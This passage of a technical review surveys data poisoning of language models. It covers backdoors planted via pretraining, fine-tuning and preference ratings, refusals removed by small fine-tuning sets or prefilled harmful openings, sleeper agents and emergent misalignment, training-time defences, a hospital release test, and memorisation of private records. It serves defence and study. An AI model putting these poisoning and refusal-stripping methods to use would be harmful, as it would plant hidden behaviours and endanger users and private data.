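The theory agrees with the experiments that an attacker's share of the data can fall a long way without weakening the attack much. It also agrees that accuracy on clean data is almost no help in detecting the poisoning, since the change in it shrinks with the square of π. But the theory does not predict that a constant number of poisoned examples is enough. Between the smallest and largest models in the 72-model test, the poisoned share fell by a factor of 22. Under the theory, the trigger would then need to be about 2.2 times as strong (22^(1/4)), but Souly and colleagues did not strengthen theirs. The theory models a single neuron sorting points, which is far simpler than a language model, so it is best taken as a reason why the required amount of poison might rise slowly.

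Percentages still matter for a different kind of harm. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, study how much worse a model becomes at predicting ordinary text as the poisoned share ε grows. They pretrained small language models with and without poison, and found that the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, Δ, roughly follows a power law:

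Δ ≈ *C*ε^*a*

The exponent *a* was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training time. This is unexpected because they also prove that the damage should generally grow as ε² if the training objective changes smoothly with ε around the best clean solution. They attribute the difference to heavy-tailed data, in which a few extreme examples carry much of the information. Limiting the influence of extreme examples protects against poison but also discards some of that information, and the best compromise changes with ε.

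In the simplified model that Halder and colleagues solve exactly, the exponent is *q*/(*q* + 2) when the number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of examples, and 2 − 2/*q* when examples are plentiful. A smaller *q* means a heavier tail. With *q* = 4, cutting the poison tenfold reduces the damage about fivefold in the first case and about 32-fold in the second.

Halder and colleagues state that they do not measure backdoors, and they use larger shares of poisoned data than backdoor research does. Their law is compatible with a constant number of poisoned examples being enough for a backdoor, which depends mainly on the few examples that contain its trigger. General quality depends on all the text a model reads, so clean text offsets poison in proportion. A developer can use the share of low-quality text in the data to judge whether it is making a model worse, but that share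 is a poor guide to whether someone could have planted a hidden behaviour.

### Whether a backdoor survives post-training

People rarely use a model straight from pretraining, so a backdoor planted at that stage has to survive the developer's post-training. Two experiments published in 2024 seem to give conflicting results on how likely that is.

Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of their models' pretraining data, then put the models through instruction fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Three of their four attacks persisted, meaning they still had a measurable effect compared with an unpoisoned model. One made models produce gibberish after a trigger, on up to 100% of prompts. Another made them repeat text from their context, a form of leakage. A third, which needed no trigger,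 made them favour a chosen product or false fact. The fourth attack targeted refusals, but Zhang and colleagues found no consistent sign that the poisoned models answered more harmful requests than clean ones.

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Sleeper Agents*. Souly and colleagues report that Hubinger's team fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family to show backdoor behaviours, then gave it standard safety training. The backdoors survived, particularly in larger models and in models trained to reason in hidden text before answering.

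The designs differ in several ways at once:

| | Zhang and colleagues | *Sleeper Agents* |
|---|---|---|
| When the poison entered | During pretraining | In fine-tuning, after pretraining |
| How concentrated it was | 0.1% of the text, at random positions | A fine-tuning stage with large amounts of malicious data |
| Models | Up to 7 billion parameters, trained briefly | Claude-family models, with more persistence at larger sizes |
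| Hidden behaviours | Gibberish, repeating the context, answering harmful requests | Inserting flaws into code, printing a hostile phrase |
| Later clean training | Instruction fine-tuning and DPO | Standard safety training, including reinforcement learning |

*Sleeper Agents* studies what happens once a capable model has thoroughly learned a backdoor. Zhang and colleagues object that the model learned it entirely through fine-tuning, and that it's unclear whether a real attacker would have access at that stage. A dishonest employee or contractor might, but someone who can only post on the web would not, so the pretraining experiment is a closer match for that attacker.

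It is harder to explain why the attack on refusals disappeared while the gibberish attack survived. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models were too weak to learn the behaviour properly. When the trigger was present, a poisoned model often produced incoherent text where a clean model would have refused. The poison had therefore had some effect, but the model couldn't write a usable answer to a harmful request, though a stronger model might have.

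The content of the post-training probably also mattered. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so it directly counters a backdoor that makes the model answer them. Ordinary post-training doesn't specifically teach a model to avoid producing gibberish after a strange string. Zhang and colleagues also drew the harmful requests in their poisoned data from the same public collection they used for safety training, which may have made this backdoor unusually easy to overwrite. Neither experiment varied these factors separately, so the relative importance of capability, timing and safety data is still unknown.

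Zhang and colleagues also looked for the smallest amount of poison that would last, testing only the gibberish attack. It clearly persisted when 0.001% of their 100 billion tokens were poisoned (1 million tokens), but not at 0.0001% (100,000 tokens). The 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues contained 420,000 tokens, which falls between the two. The comparison is rough because the two groups wrote different kinds of documents, but it suggests that planting a simple backdoor and making it outlast post-training may take similar amounts of poison.

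For a harder behaviour, they seem to be much further apart. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the most complete test so far in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They planted a backdoor for computer-using agents in pretraining and followed it through clean instruction fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, their largest model, at 4 billion parameters, still showed the behaviour after this training on 92.7% of test prompts for one kind of trigger and 10.5% for another. These rates are higher than an attacker would get from a single attempt, because a prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts worked.

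When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 documents, using the weaker kind of trigger, the rate fell to 1.4%. Those documents held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than were in the 250 documents that planted the gibberish backdoor. The 1.4% comes from a single training run and is noisy; a run with twenty times as much poison reached only 0.8%. Even so, the backdoor never fired on the same tasks without the trigger, so a small effect had survived the whole process.

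### How clean training wears a backdoor down

A backdoor that survives later training is often weaker than it was. Souly and colleagues continued pretraining several poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The attack success rate fell slowly, and the speed depended on how the poison had been mixed into the data, though they could not explain why. In one case the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each further drop of the same size takes several times as much clean training as the one before, and the backdoor can keep working at a low rate for a long time.

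Clean fine-tuning had a stronger effect. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning and followed them with clean ones, the attack's success rate fell to nearly zero after about 100,000 clean examples.

Examples that directly opposed the hidden behaviour gave the quickest results. For the language-switching backdoors, the stand-in for safety training was a set of examples in which users asked questions in German and the model answered in English. A hundred of these examples brought the backdoor's success rate below 30% in a poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo, and a similar treatment brought it close to zero in Pythia. None of the examples needed to contain the trigger. This qualifies the explanation of why clean data fails to dilute a backdoor, because clean data can weaken one considerably if it trains against the response.

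But Souly and colleagues could write examples to counter their backdoor because they knew what it did, and a developer with a suspect model usually doesn't. Backdoors against refusal are a partial exception, because safety training already works against harmful compliance. There is therefore some reason to expect these backdoors to be more fragile than others when they come from pretraining, as Zhang and colleagues found. This doesn't apply to a backdoor that someone plants after safety training, since there may be no later training to remove it.

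### What the 250-document result does not show

Some accounts of the 72-model test make its findings sound broader than they were. Fortune (2025) reported that the same small amount of bad data affected "the largest models on the market", but the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models. In a short summary posted at Oxford, Souly and colleagues write that the backdoor works "regardless of model size or training data volume", though their next sentence gives the range they tested. A reader could easily conclude that 250 documents will permanently corrupt any model.

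Other accounts were more careful. Anthropic, which took part in the research, limited the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". The AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* says that attacks "may be easier than previously believed". The Decoder noted that an attacker still has to reach the training data and that the poison must survive the defences applied after training.

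The claim that backdoors are permanent is the least defensible part of the popular version. The 72 models did not go through realistic post-training, and Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate a complete attack that lasts through it. In their follow-up tests, training on clean data weakened backdoors, sometimes almost eliminating them.

"Corrupt" is also too broad a word here, since producing gibberish is about the simplest thing a backdoor can do. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model a complex policy for stealing data. Hu and colleagues' weak result with 2,500 documents supports that caution, although their models were also small and the 1.4% rate was measured after a full course of post-training.

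Post-training also can't be relied on to remove poison introduced in pretraining. Zhang and colleagues found that three of four attacks survived it, and Hu and colleagues found that another kind of attack survived post-training that included reinforcement learning. A developer can reasonably treat a few hundred documents as enough to *attempt* a simple backdoor in a model of moderate size. No public experiment gives a reliable number for complex behaviours, much larger models or production-scale post-training.

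### An estimate for the hospital

The hospital that wants to fine-tune an assistant on 20,000 examples can estimate its risk better, because the fine-tuning results apply to datasets of about that size. It should start with the number of poisoned examples an attack needs. GPT-3.5-turbo learned to switch languages from between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, and 90 is 0.45% of the hospital's data. A rule that accepted any dataset with fewer than 1% bad examples would let through up to 199.

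The hospital can then check, for each source in its inventory, whether one person could add about 50 examples. If ten writers produced the contractor's 3,000 questions and answers, each supplied around 300, so any one of them could do it alone. The public dataset of 4,600 medical questions is worse, because the hospital doesn't know how many of its examples a single forum user wrote. The 12,000 old discharge letters do little to protect against poisoning from either source, because they are unlikely to contain a trigger that somebody chose for its rarity.

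Fifty is a rough figure and should not be treated as a safe limit, because Llama needed fewer poisoned examples than GPT-3.5-turbo before it complied with harmful requests, and a higher learning rate lowered the number further. The hospital also can't count on removing a backdoor by training on the suspect sources first and its own letters afterwards. Removing one from Llama through later training took about 100,000 clean examples, five times as many as the hospital has.

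## Keeping refusals intact when fine-tuning on data from others

Even harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals, so counting the hostile examples in a dataset is not enough to protect those refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested this on two models that already refused harmful requests, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They fine-tuned each model on several datasets, gave the fine-tuned models 330 harmful requests, and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5 for harm. The table gives the share of requests whose answers got the worst grade, before and after fine-tuning.

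| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, another such set | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting figures differ because each dataset came with its own standing instructions to the model.

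In the first two rows, a hostile customer removes the refusals on purpose, which cost less than $0.20 with ten examples. In the last two, a customer who means no harm weakens them by accident. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may partly forget its safety training, or that training it to be helpful may conflict with training it to refuse. The model complied with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning more often than with other harmful requests in every case of harmless fine-tuning they examined.

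They also trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to drop its refusals only when a trigger was present. Its answers received the worst grade for 4.2% of plain harmful requests and for 63.3% of the same requests with the trigger added. Testing with only plain harmful requests would therefore detect the lost refusals in the table but mostly miss this one.

### Why refusals are easy to undo

A year later, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) proposed an explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful test requests with one of two stock refusal phrases. When the researchers forced the version of Llama without safety training to begin its answers with a phrase of this kind, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending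 on the phrase. Google's Gemma behaved the same way. A model learns from pretraining that an opening apology is usually followed by a refusal.

Conversely, when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained Llama produced harmful text 42.1% of the time. They also compared the model's predictions with and without safety training at each position in a harmful answer, and found most of the difference in the opening tokens.

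Ordinary safety training does little to teach a model to refuse partway through an answer. The example refusals that people write don't begin halfway through a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores only what the language model itself produces, and once its answers reliably open with a refusal, training has almost nothing left to correct later in the answer.

Refusals are fragile in fine-tuning because they depend largely on the first few words of the answer. Harmful examples differ most from the model's predictions in those words, so training changes the predictions there most. In one run on 100 harmful examples, the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 76.4% after four parameter updates and 87.9% after six.

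The measurements come from small models released in 2023 and 2024. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models' refusals as concentrated in the first few tokens, but it cites the 2024 work for this. Its method trains a model to assess a request before deciding whether to answer, which spreads the effect of safety training over the whole assessment.

### Poisoned preference ratings

An attacker who rates answers can influence a model less directly. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated a rater who writes harmful prompts containing a trigger and marks the more harmful of two answers as better. They altered part of a public set of ratings from Anthropic, trained reward models on the altered set, and used those to train Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

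A small amount of poisoned data was enough to corrupt the reward model. Without poison, the smaller reward model preferred the safer of two answers 73.3% of the time on prompts with the trigger. After the researchers altered 0.5% of the ratings, or 212 conversations, that rate fell to 42.5%, while accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at 74.5%.

The language model was much harder to corrupt. At both sizes, the backdoor appeared only when about 5% of the ratings were false (roughly 2,100 conversations). The attacker can choose prompts and ratings, but the language model itself produces the answers it learns from in reinforcement learning. If it never produces a harmful answer, the corrupted reward model can't reward one. Rando and Tramèr also suspect that this kind of training tolerates false ratings well because honest raters disagree so often.

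The backdoor worked even on harmful topics that the poisoned data did not cover, whereas supervised training on the same data had no such general effect.

For preference data, it is still unclear whether the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. Souly and colleagues found that the number matters more. Rando and Tramèr suggest that the share does, because running reinforcement learning twice over data with 3% poison produced a weaker backdoor than one pass at 5%, even though the two passes included more poisoned prompts. But the second pass only repeated the same prompts, and they did not enlarge the dataset while keeping the number of poisoned ratings fixed.

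The 5% figure also depends on the setup. Rando and Tramèr assumed that nobody checked the ratings and that the developer used the same prompts in both stages. When they poisoned only prompts about one harmful topic, 3% was enough for that topic.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses no reward model, may need less poison. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoors, relays a finding that 0.5% can be enough for harmful behaviour under DPO, and that simple checks for anomalous data did not prevent it. Other results are less alarming:

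- *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% of the pairs so that the better-rated answer was hostile towards AI. After DPO, a Qwen model preferred the attacker's answer in 99.6% of the poisoned training pairs, up from 1.3%, but showed the hostility on new prompts only to a limited extent. Its score on the ordinary benchmark still improved.
- *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) tested poison that arrives through ordinary users' feedback. With 10% of 2,000 pairs poisoned, the planted content appeared in 5% of open-ended answers, and general ability did not measurably change.
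- *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis in which an attacker who can only add ratings to an existing set may need a large number of them.

DPO trains a model to make one answer more likely relative to another, and the model can do this without making the preferred answer likely in absolute terms. It can therefore learn to rank the attacker's answer higher without often writing it. A developer who uses DPO should not rely on the 5% figure, because Rando and Tramèr measured it for a different method.

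### Narrow training that causes broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning can do more than remove refusals. It can also cause what researchers call emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment that started this line of research, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code. The model then gave some harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make money quickly.

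Emergent misalignment differs from lost refusals because it can appear in response to harmless requests. A model might still refuse to write malware but give dangerous advice to someone who says they are bored. Domingues and colleagues count a change as emergent misalignment only if fine-tuning caused it, if both the question and the bad content lie outside the subject of the training data, and if the model has not simply become less competent. A medical assistant that gives bad medical advice after training on bad medical advice does not meet this definition.

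Later researchers have reproduced the effect at varying rates. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that 26.8% of responses were misaligned after fine-tuning on a narrow medical dataset, 34.5% after a financial one and 27.3% after a sports one. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports rates from 16.67% to 35%, while models fine-tuned on examples of good behavior in the same domains rarely misbehaved. It also reports that fine-tuning on the bad data suppressed internal features associated with refusing and with responding to people in crisis.

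*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), by contrast, found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and mainly in those with more than 200 billion parameters. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites another study of open models that found a rate well under 1%.

Differences in measurement probably account for some of this spread. Many studies have used about fifty test questions at most, and some fewer than ten. Domingues and colleagues note that the misalignment rate also depends on which model grades the answers and on the score below which an answer counts as misaligned. They built a larger test with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. They ran it on eight models and thirteen fine-tuning datasets, and for twelve of the datasets they trained a matching control on the same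 prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no misalignment, so the bad answers caused it, not the topic or the fine-tuning itself. Models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate could misbehave in very different ways.

Papers also disagree on how easily the effect can be reversed. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a small amount of harmless fine-tuning, even on an unrelated subject, can undo it. The paper attributes the misbehaviour to internal features that represent a kind of character, and one of these sometimes revealed the problem before tests of the model's answers did. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) also reproduced the misalignment in *An Emergent Mirage*. However, the apparently quick recovery largely disappeared once they controlled for response length, so a short period of clean training is not a dependable repair.

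A contractor's subtly wrong medical answers could affect the hospital assistant's behaviour outside medicine as well as its medical accuracy. But Betley and colleagues' model was fine-tuned only on bad examples, whereas the contractor's answers would be mixed with thousands of ordinary letters, so the published rates can't be applied to the hospital.

### Whether larger models are more susceptible

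Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used harmless data with up to 2% poisoned examples mixed in, and compared each model's behaviour before and after fine-tuning. They ran three tests, using answers to harmful requests, politically slanted text, and a backdoor that inserted flaws into code.

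Larger models learned the harmful answers and the political slant more readily, and the trend was statistically clear after five passes over the data (*p* = 0.001 and 0.022). They also seemed to learn the backdoor more readily, but that result could have been chance (*p* = 0.129). Google's Gemma 2 family was an exception. Its larger versions seemed less susceptible, possibly because its smallest version was unusually vulnerable. Bowen and colleagues offer two explanations for the general trend, that larger models learn more from each example and that their safety training may be easier to remove, but they can't distinguish between these from their experiment.

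Results for other kinds of poisoning show no consistent effect of model size. Rando and Tramèr saw no difference between models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 models on poisoned preference data and found that greater size helped in some model families but not in others. Li and colleagues found that the success of attacks on fine-tuning depended heavily on the model and did not rise or fall steadily with size. These results give a buyer no reason to expect a larger model to keep its refusals better, and the best evidence on general loss of refusals suggests that larger models keep them worse.

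### Safeguards during training and what they cost

The simplest safeguard is to add examples of harmful requests with refusals to the customer's data. In 2023 experiments by Qi and colleagues, adding 100 such examples to 100 harmful ones cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of worst-graded answers from 91.8% to 23.0%. With the harmless Alpaca data, 250 refusals lowered the rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, and 1,000 did no better (22.1%). Both models still gave such answers more often than before fine-tuning. The refusals take little effort to add, but too many may teach the model to refuse harmless questions. Plain refusals also guard poorly against a trigger, since the backdoored model described earlier had them in its training data too.

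A developer can also train a model, before customers get it, to refuse even after it has started a harmful answer. In 2024, Qi and colleagues trained Llama on 256 artificial examples in which a response starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal, along with ordinary instructions to preserve its usefulness. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the model then continued harmfully 2.8% of the time, down from 42.1%. Its win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. Its refusals also held up better under fine-tuning on harmless data, but fine-tuning on deliberately harmful data could still remove them.

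#### Penalising changes to the opening

If refusals depend on the opening tokens, a fine-tuning service can protect them by making those tokens hard to change. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in the example answers. Qi and colleagues replaced its objective with this one, which the training software makes as small as possible:

loss = −Σₜ (2/βₜ) × log σ(βₜ × log *r*ₜ)

The terms are:

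- *t* is a position in the example answer, and Σₜ adds up the loss over all positions.
- *r*ₜ is the probability that the model in training assigns to the example's token at position *t*, divided by the probability that the original safety-trained model assigns to it. It starts at 1 and grows as fine-tuning makes the token more likely.
- σ is the sigmoid function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). It makes the benefit of raising *r*ₜ level off.
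- βₜ sets how soon that happens at position *t*. A larger value ties the model more closely to its original behaviour.
- 2/βₜ is a scaling factor that makes the first update the same size as in ordinary fine-tuning.

The effect is easier to see in the weight that each token gets during training, compared with ordinary fine-tuning:

weight = 2/(1 + *r*ₜ^βₜ)

| How much likelier the token has become (*r*ₜ) | Weight with βₜ = 2 | Weight with βₜ = 0.1 |
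|---|---|---|
| No change (1) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Twice as likely (2) | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| Ten times as likely (10) | 0.02 | 0.89 |

Qi and colleagues used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Training can therefore shift the first five tokens a little before it almost stops changing them, while the rest of the answer adapts nearly as usual. The table below gives their results for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

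| Fine-tuning data | Harmful answers, ordinary method | Harmful answers, constrained method | Task score, ordinary → constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | – |
| Backdoor, trigger present | 90.9% | 10.9% | – |
| Summaries of conversations | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 → 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 → 98.5 |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 → 37.4 |

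Scores on most tasks fell only slightly, but Llama's mathematics score fell by more than four points. On Gemma, the constrained method did not lower the mathematics score, and it cut the backdoor's success rate from 82.3% to 1.9%. The service also has to compute the original model's probabilities for every training example. The constraint protects only models whose training the provider runs, because someone who has downloaded the parameters can leave it out of their own training software.

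#### Restricting how far the parameters move

A customer who can't change the training objective can still lower the learning rate, use larger batches or stop training earlier. In the 2023 harmless-data tests, higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened refusals more. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that models usually mastered the task before they became misaligned, and that stopping at that point avoided misalignment in most cases while keeping over 90% of task performance. If the provider doesn't release intermediate versions of the model, the customer can lower the learning rate instead, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of task performance. These figures are for emergent misalignment, and backdoors may respond differently.

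More elaborate restrictions don't necessarily work better. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, 2026) compared defences against five backdoors in four models. One defence, CROW, penalises a model during training if small disturbances make its internal layers inconsistent with one another. It lowered the average attack success rate only from 74.6% to 68.6%, and on one model the backdoor worked better with CROW than without it. It also nearly doubled the total running time, from 4.68 to 9.15 minutes. CleanGen, which checks for suspicious tokens as the model answers, lowered the average to 49.0% but took 33.67 minutes. Halloran and Bhatt were promoting a rival method, which rewrites the training examples beforehand, so their comparison needs independent confirmation.

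#### Removing knowledge and planting a defensive backdoor

A developer can limit the harm from lost refusals by removing dangerous material before pretraining, since a model that never learned how to make a weapon has less to disclose. In 2023 Qi and colleagues expected stricter selection of pretraining data to reduce the scope and severity of harmful answers without preventing them altogether. Filtering is expensive because it has to happen before the model is trained from scratch, and it may remove knowledge that doctors or safety engineers need. It also leaves refusals as fragile as before. Cleaner pretraining data does not appear to prevent emergent misalignment either. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites a study that tried four versions of the pretraining data and found emergent misalignment after narrow fine-tuning with every version.

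A provider could also use a backdoor defensively. It would mix the customer's training data with examples of refusals that contain a secret signal, then put the same signal in front of every request to the finished model. The customer's examples would not contain the signal, so they would be less likely to overwrite the refusals tied to it. The backdoored GPT-3.5 Turbo shows that a model can give opposite responses to the same request depending on whether a signal is present. The provider would have to keep the signal secret and check that it doesn't make the model refuse harmless questions. It would also have to run the finished model itself, so this defence can't protect a model that customers download.

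#### Attackers who know the defence

Most of these results come from attacks that were not designed to defeat the defence being tested. Qi and colleagues tested their constrained objective on older attacks from the 2023 paper, so the 4.6% and 10.9% are estimates for an attacker who does not adapt. The constraint relies on one known feature of refusals, and an informed attacker would look for a way around it.

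Li and colleagues paired defences built for one stage of fine-tuning with attacks from another, and found that the protection rarely carried over. Domingues and colleagues also cite work in which some treatments for emergent misalignment only hid it. The treated models passed standard tests but still misbehaved in particular contexts. A provider that reports a low attack success rate should say whether the testers knew how the defence worked and tried to beat it.

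### What fine-tuning services screen

A provider can check the uploaded data, the finished model or both. In 2023, OpenAI's screening of fine-tuning data flagged none of the 100 openly harmful examples that Qi and colleagues uploaded. Better screening was already possible, since GPT-4, used as a judge, gave all 100 the worst grade. But judging content can still miss dangerous data. Another ten examples contained nothing explicitly harmful and passed every check the researchers tried, yet fine-tuning on them removed most refusals.

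By 2024 OpenAI was also testing models after fine-tuning. When Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on data containing harmful answers, OpenAI's system detected the resulting behaviour and disabled both models. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had no such check. The check did not stop a version of GPT-4o that had learned a strong political bias. Bowen and colleagues also found that lightly disguised harmful examples could pass the screening, and that a model fine-tuned on them refused only 4% of harmful requests.

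OpenAI has since moved on to other models, so a customer can't assume the same checks apply today. Before uploading data, the hospital should ask its provider which models are available for fine-tuning, whether the provider screens both the data and the finished model, and whether it adds refusals or constrains the training. The hospital should also ask what the provider will report if a check fails, because a rejected upload may be the first sign that something is wrong with a supplier's examples.

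### A release test for the hospital

Whatever the provider does, the hospital should compare the model before and after fine-tuning, using the same questions and standing instructions. It needs at least three sets of questions: harmful requests that the assistant should refuse, harmless requests that sound dangerous, and samples of the real work. The second set matters as much as the first because clinical staff often have good reasons to ask about lethal doses.

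Suppose the hospital trains one version of the model on its 12,000 letters and the contractor's 3,000 questions and answers. It trains a second version on the letters alone to see which source caused any change. It trains a third on both sources plus some refusals.

| Test | Original model | Letters and contractor's data | Letters only | Everything plus refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused, of 300 | 291 (97%) | 264 (88%) | 288 (96%) | 288 (96%) |
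| Harmless requests refused, of 200 | 8 (4%) | 14 (7%) | 9 (4.5%) | 26 (13%) |
| Draft letters a doctor accepts, of 100 | 61 | 84 | 83 | 82 |

If the hospital looked only at the letters, it would release the first version, which refuses 27 fewer harmful requests than the original model, a drop of 9 percentage points. If 30 requests went from refused to answered and 3 went the other way, the standard error is about 1.8 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The rise in refusals of harmless requests, from 8 to 14, is much less certain.

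Training on the letters alone barely changed the refusals, so the contractor's data is the likely cause of the damage. Training on Alpaca did similar damage with no attacker involved, so the damage isn't evidence of an attack. Adding refusals to the training data restored the result in the first row but more than tripled the refusals of harmless requests. The hospital's best choice is to release the letters-only version for drafting letters and hold back the question-answering assistant until someone has read the contractor's examples.

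The test would be more informative if its harmful requests covered many subjects, since the model may refuse fewer requests about fraud and malware while still refusing others. Someone should also separate real refusals from confused answers, because a model that has become incoherent could otherwise look safe. Asking ordinary open questions and scoring the answers for several kinds of misbehaviour, as Domingues and colleagues do, might help the hospital notice emergent misalignment.

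The hospital can also compare what the two models write on each of its tasks. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) studies poison that a whole task activates, such as poison that makes the model insert a chosen name into every summary. Its method finds the tasks on which the fine-tuned model's predictions differ most from the original's, then searches the fine-tuned model's answers for recurring phrases that the original never produces. The paper tests the method on 216 poisoned models and reports few false alarms on clean ones. The method requires a list of tasks that includes the poisoned one, and it looks for repeated content, so it does not test for missing refusals.

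None of this can rule out a refusal backdoor. If the hospital's 300 harmful requests produced the worst-graded answers at the same rates as the 2023 benchmark, the original GPT-3.5 Turbo would give about 5 such answers and the backdoored version about 13, a difference that might fall within a loose threshold. With the trigger added, the backdoored version would give about 190. The hospital can't run that test without knowing the trigger, and testing more requests without it would only measure the untriggered rate more precisely.

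## Protecting private training records from leakage caused by poisoning

The letters-only assistant from the hospital's release test kept its refusals, but it was trained on 12,000 letters about real patients and may have memorised parts of them. An outsider who can add text to the training data may be able to make those parts easier to extract without seeing the letters.

### What models memorise without any poison

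Language models memorise some of their training data even when nobody has tampered with it. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, showed this with GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. They used it to generate a large amount of text and picked out passages to which GPT-2 gave a far higher probability than a second language model did. Of the 1,800 passages they checked, more than 600 were word-for-word copies of training text. One contained a person's name, address, e-mail address, phone number and fax number. These figures measure how well the search worked, not how much of its 40 gigabytes of training text GPT-2 had memorised.

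A model can memorise individual passages without much change to its average loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces. GPT-2 did so, although many people had assumed that a model trained on so much text would not. Its loss was only about 10% lower on its training text than on new text. Some of the recovered passages came from a single web page, and larger versions of GPT-2 were more vulnerable than smaller ones.

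Not all memorisation is harmful, since a model has to memorise how to spell. Carlini and colleagues therefore count how many training documents contain a string. They call a string *k*-eidetic memorised if a user can get the model to produce it and it appears in at most *k* training documents. A low *k* is more worrying because a patient's phone number may appear in only one document, while a city's postcode may appear in thousands.

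Fine-tuning on private records can have the same effect. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) studies models trained on data such as health records, where personal details appear only in the input and never in the answers the model learns to write. The paper tests whether these details can still leak by giving the model the exact text that preceded a detail and checking whether it outputs the detail.

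### Measuring memorisation with exposure

A team can measure memorisation by planting a secret of its own. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) introduced the method and applied it to Smart Compose, Google's system for suggesting the next words of an e-mail. The tester inserts a random code, called a canary, into the training data. After training, the tester ranks every code of the same format by the probability that the model gives it, and notes where the real one comes. Exposure is then:

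exposure = log₂(number of possible codes) − log₂(rank of the real code)

Suppose the hospital plants a random six-digit code. There are a million possibilities, and log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 19.9.

| Rank of the real code | Calculation | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.9 − 0 | 19.9 bits |
| 1,000 | 19.9 − 10.0 | 9.9 bits |
| 500,000 | 19.9 − 18.9 | 1.0 bit |

If the code ranks first, an attacker who tries the most likely codes in order needs one guess. Each bit of exposure halves the number of guesses. *Secrets Everywhere* (2026), an audit of models that predict people's movements, describes an exposure of zero as no memorisation. But a code the model has never seen gets a random rank, so it scores about 1.4 bits on average. One low score therefore means very little. A score of 10 bits is much stronger evidence of memorisation, because an unseen code reaches it by luck only about once in 1,000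 tries.

### How an attacker exposes a record they have never seen

Training on one letter normally changes a model only slightly. To make a number in that letter easier to extract, an attacker must make the letter change the model more, but doesn't need to know the number. The attacker can do this by adding misleading examples with a similar setting to the training data, which teach the model to expect something else where the number belongs. The genuine letter then contradicts what the model has learned, so training on it changes the model more.

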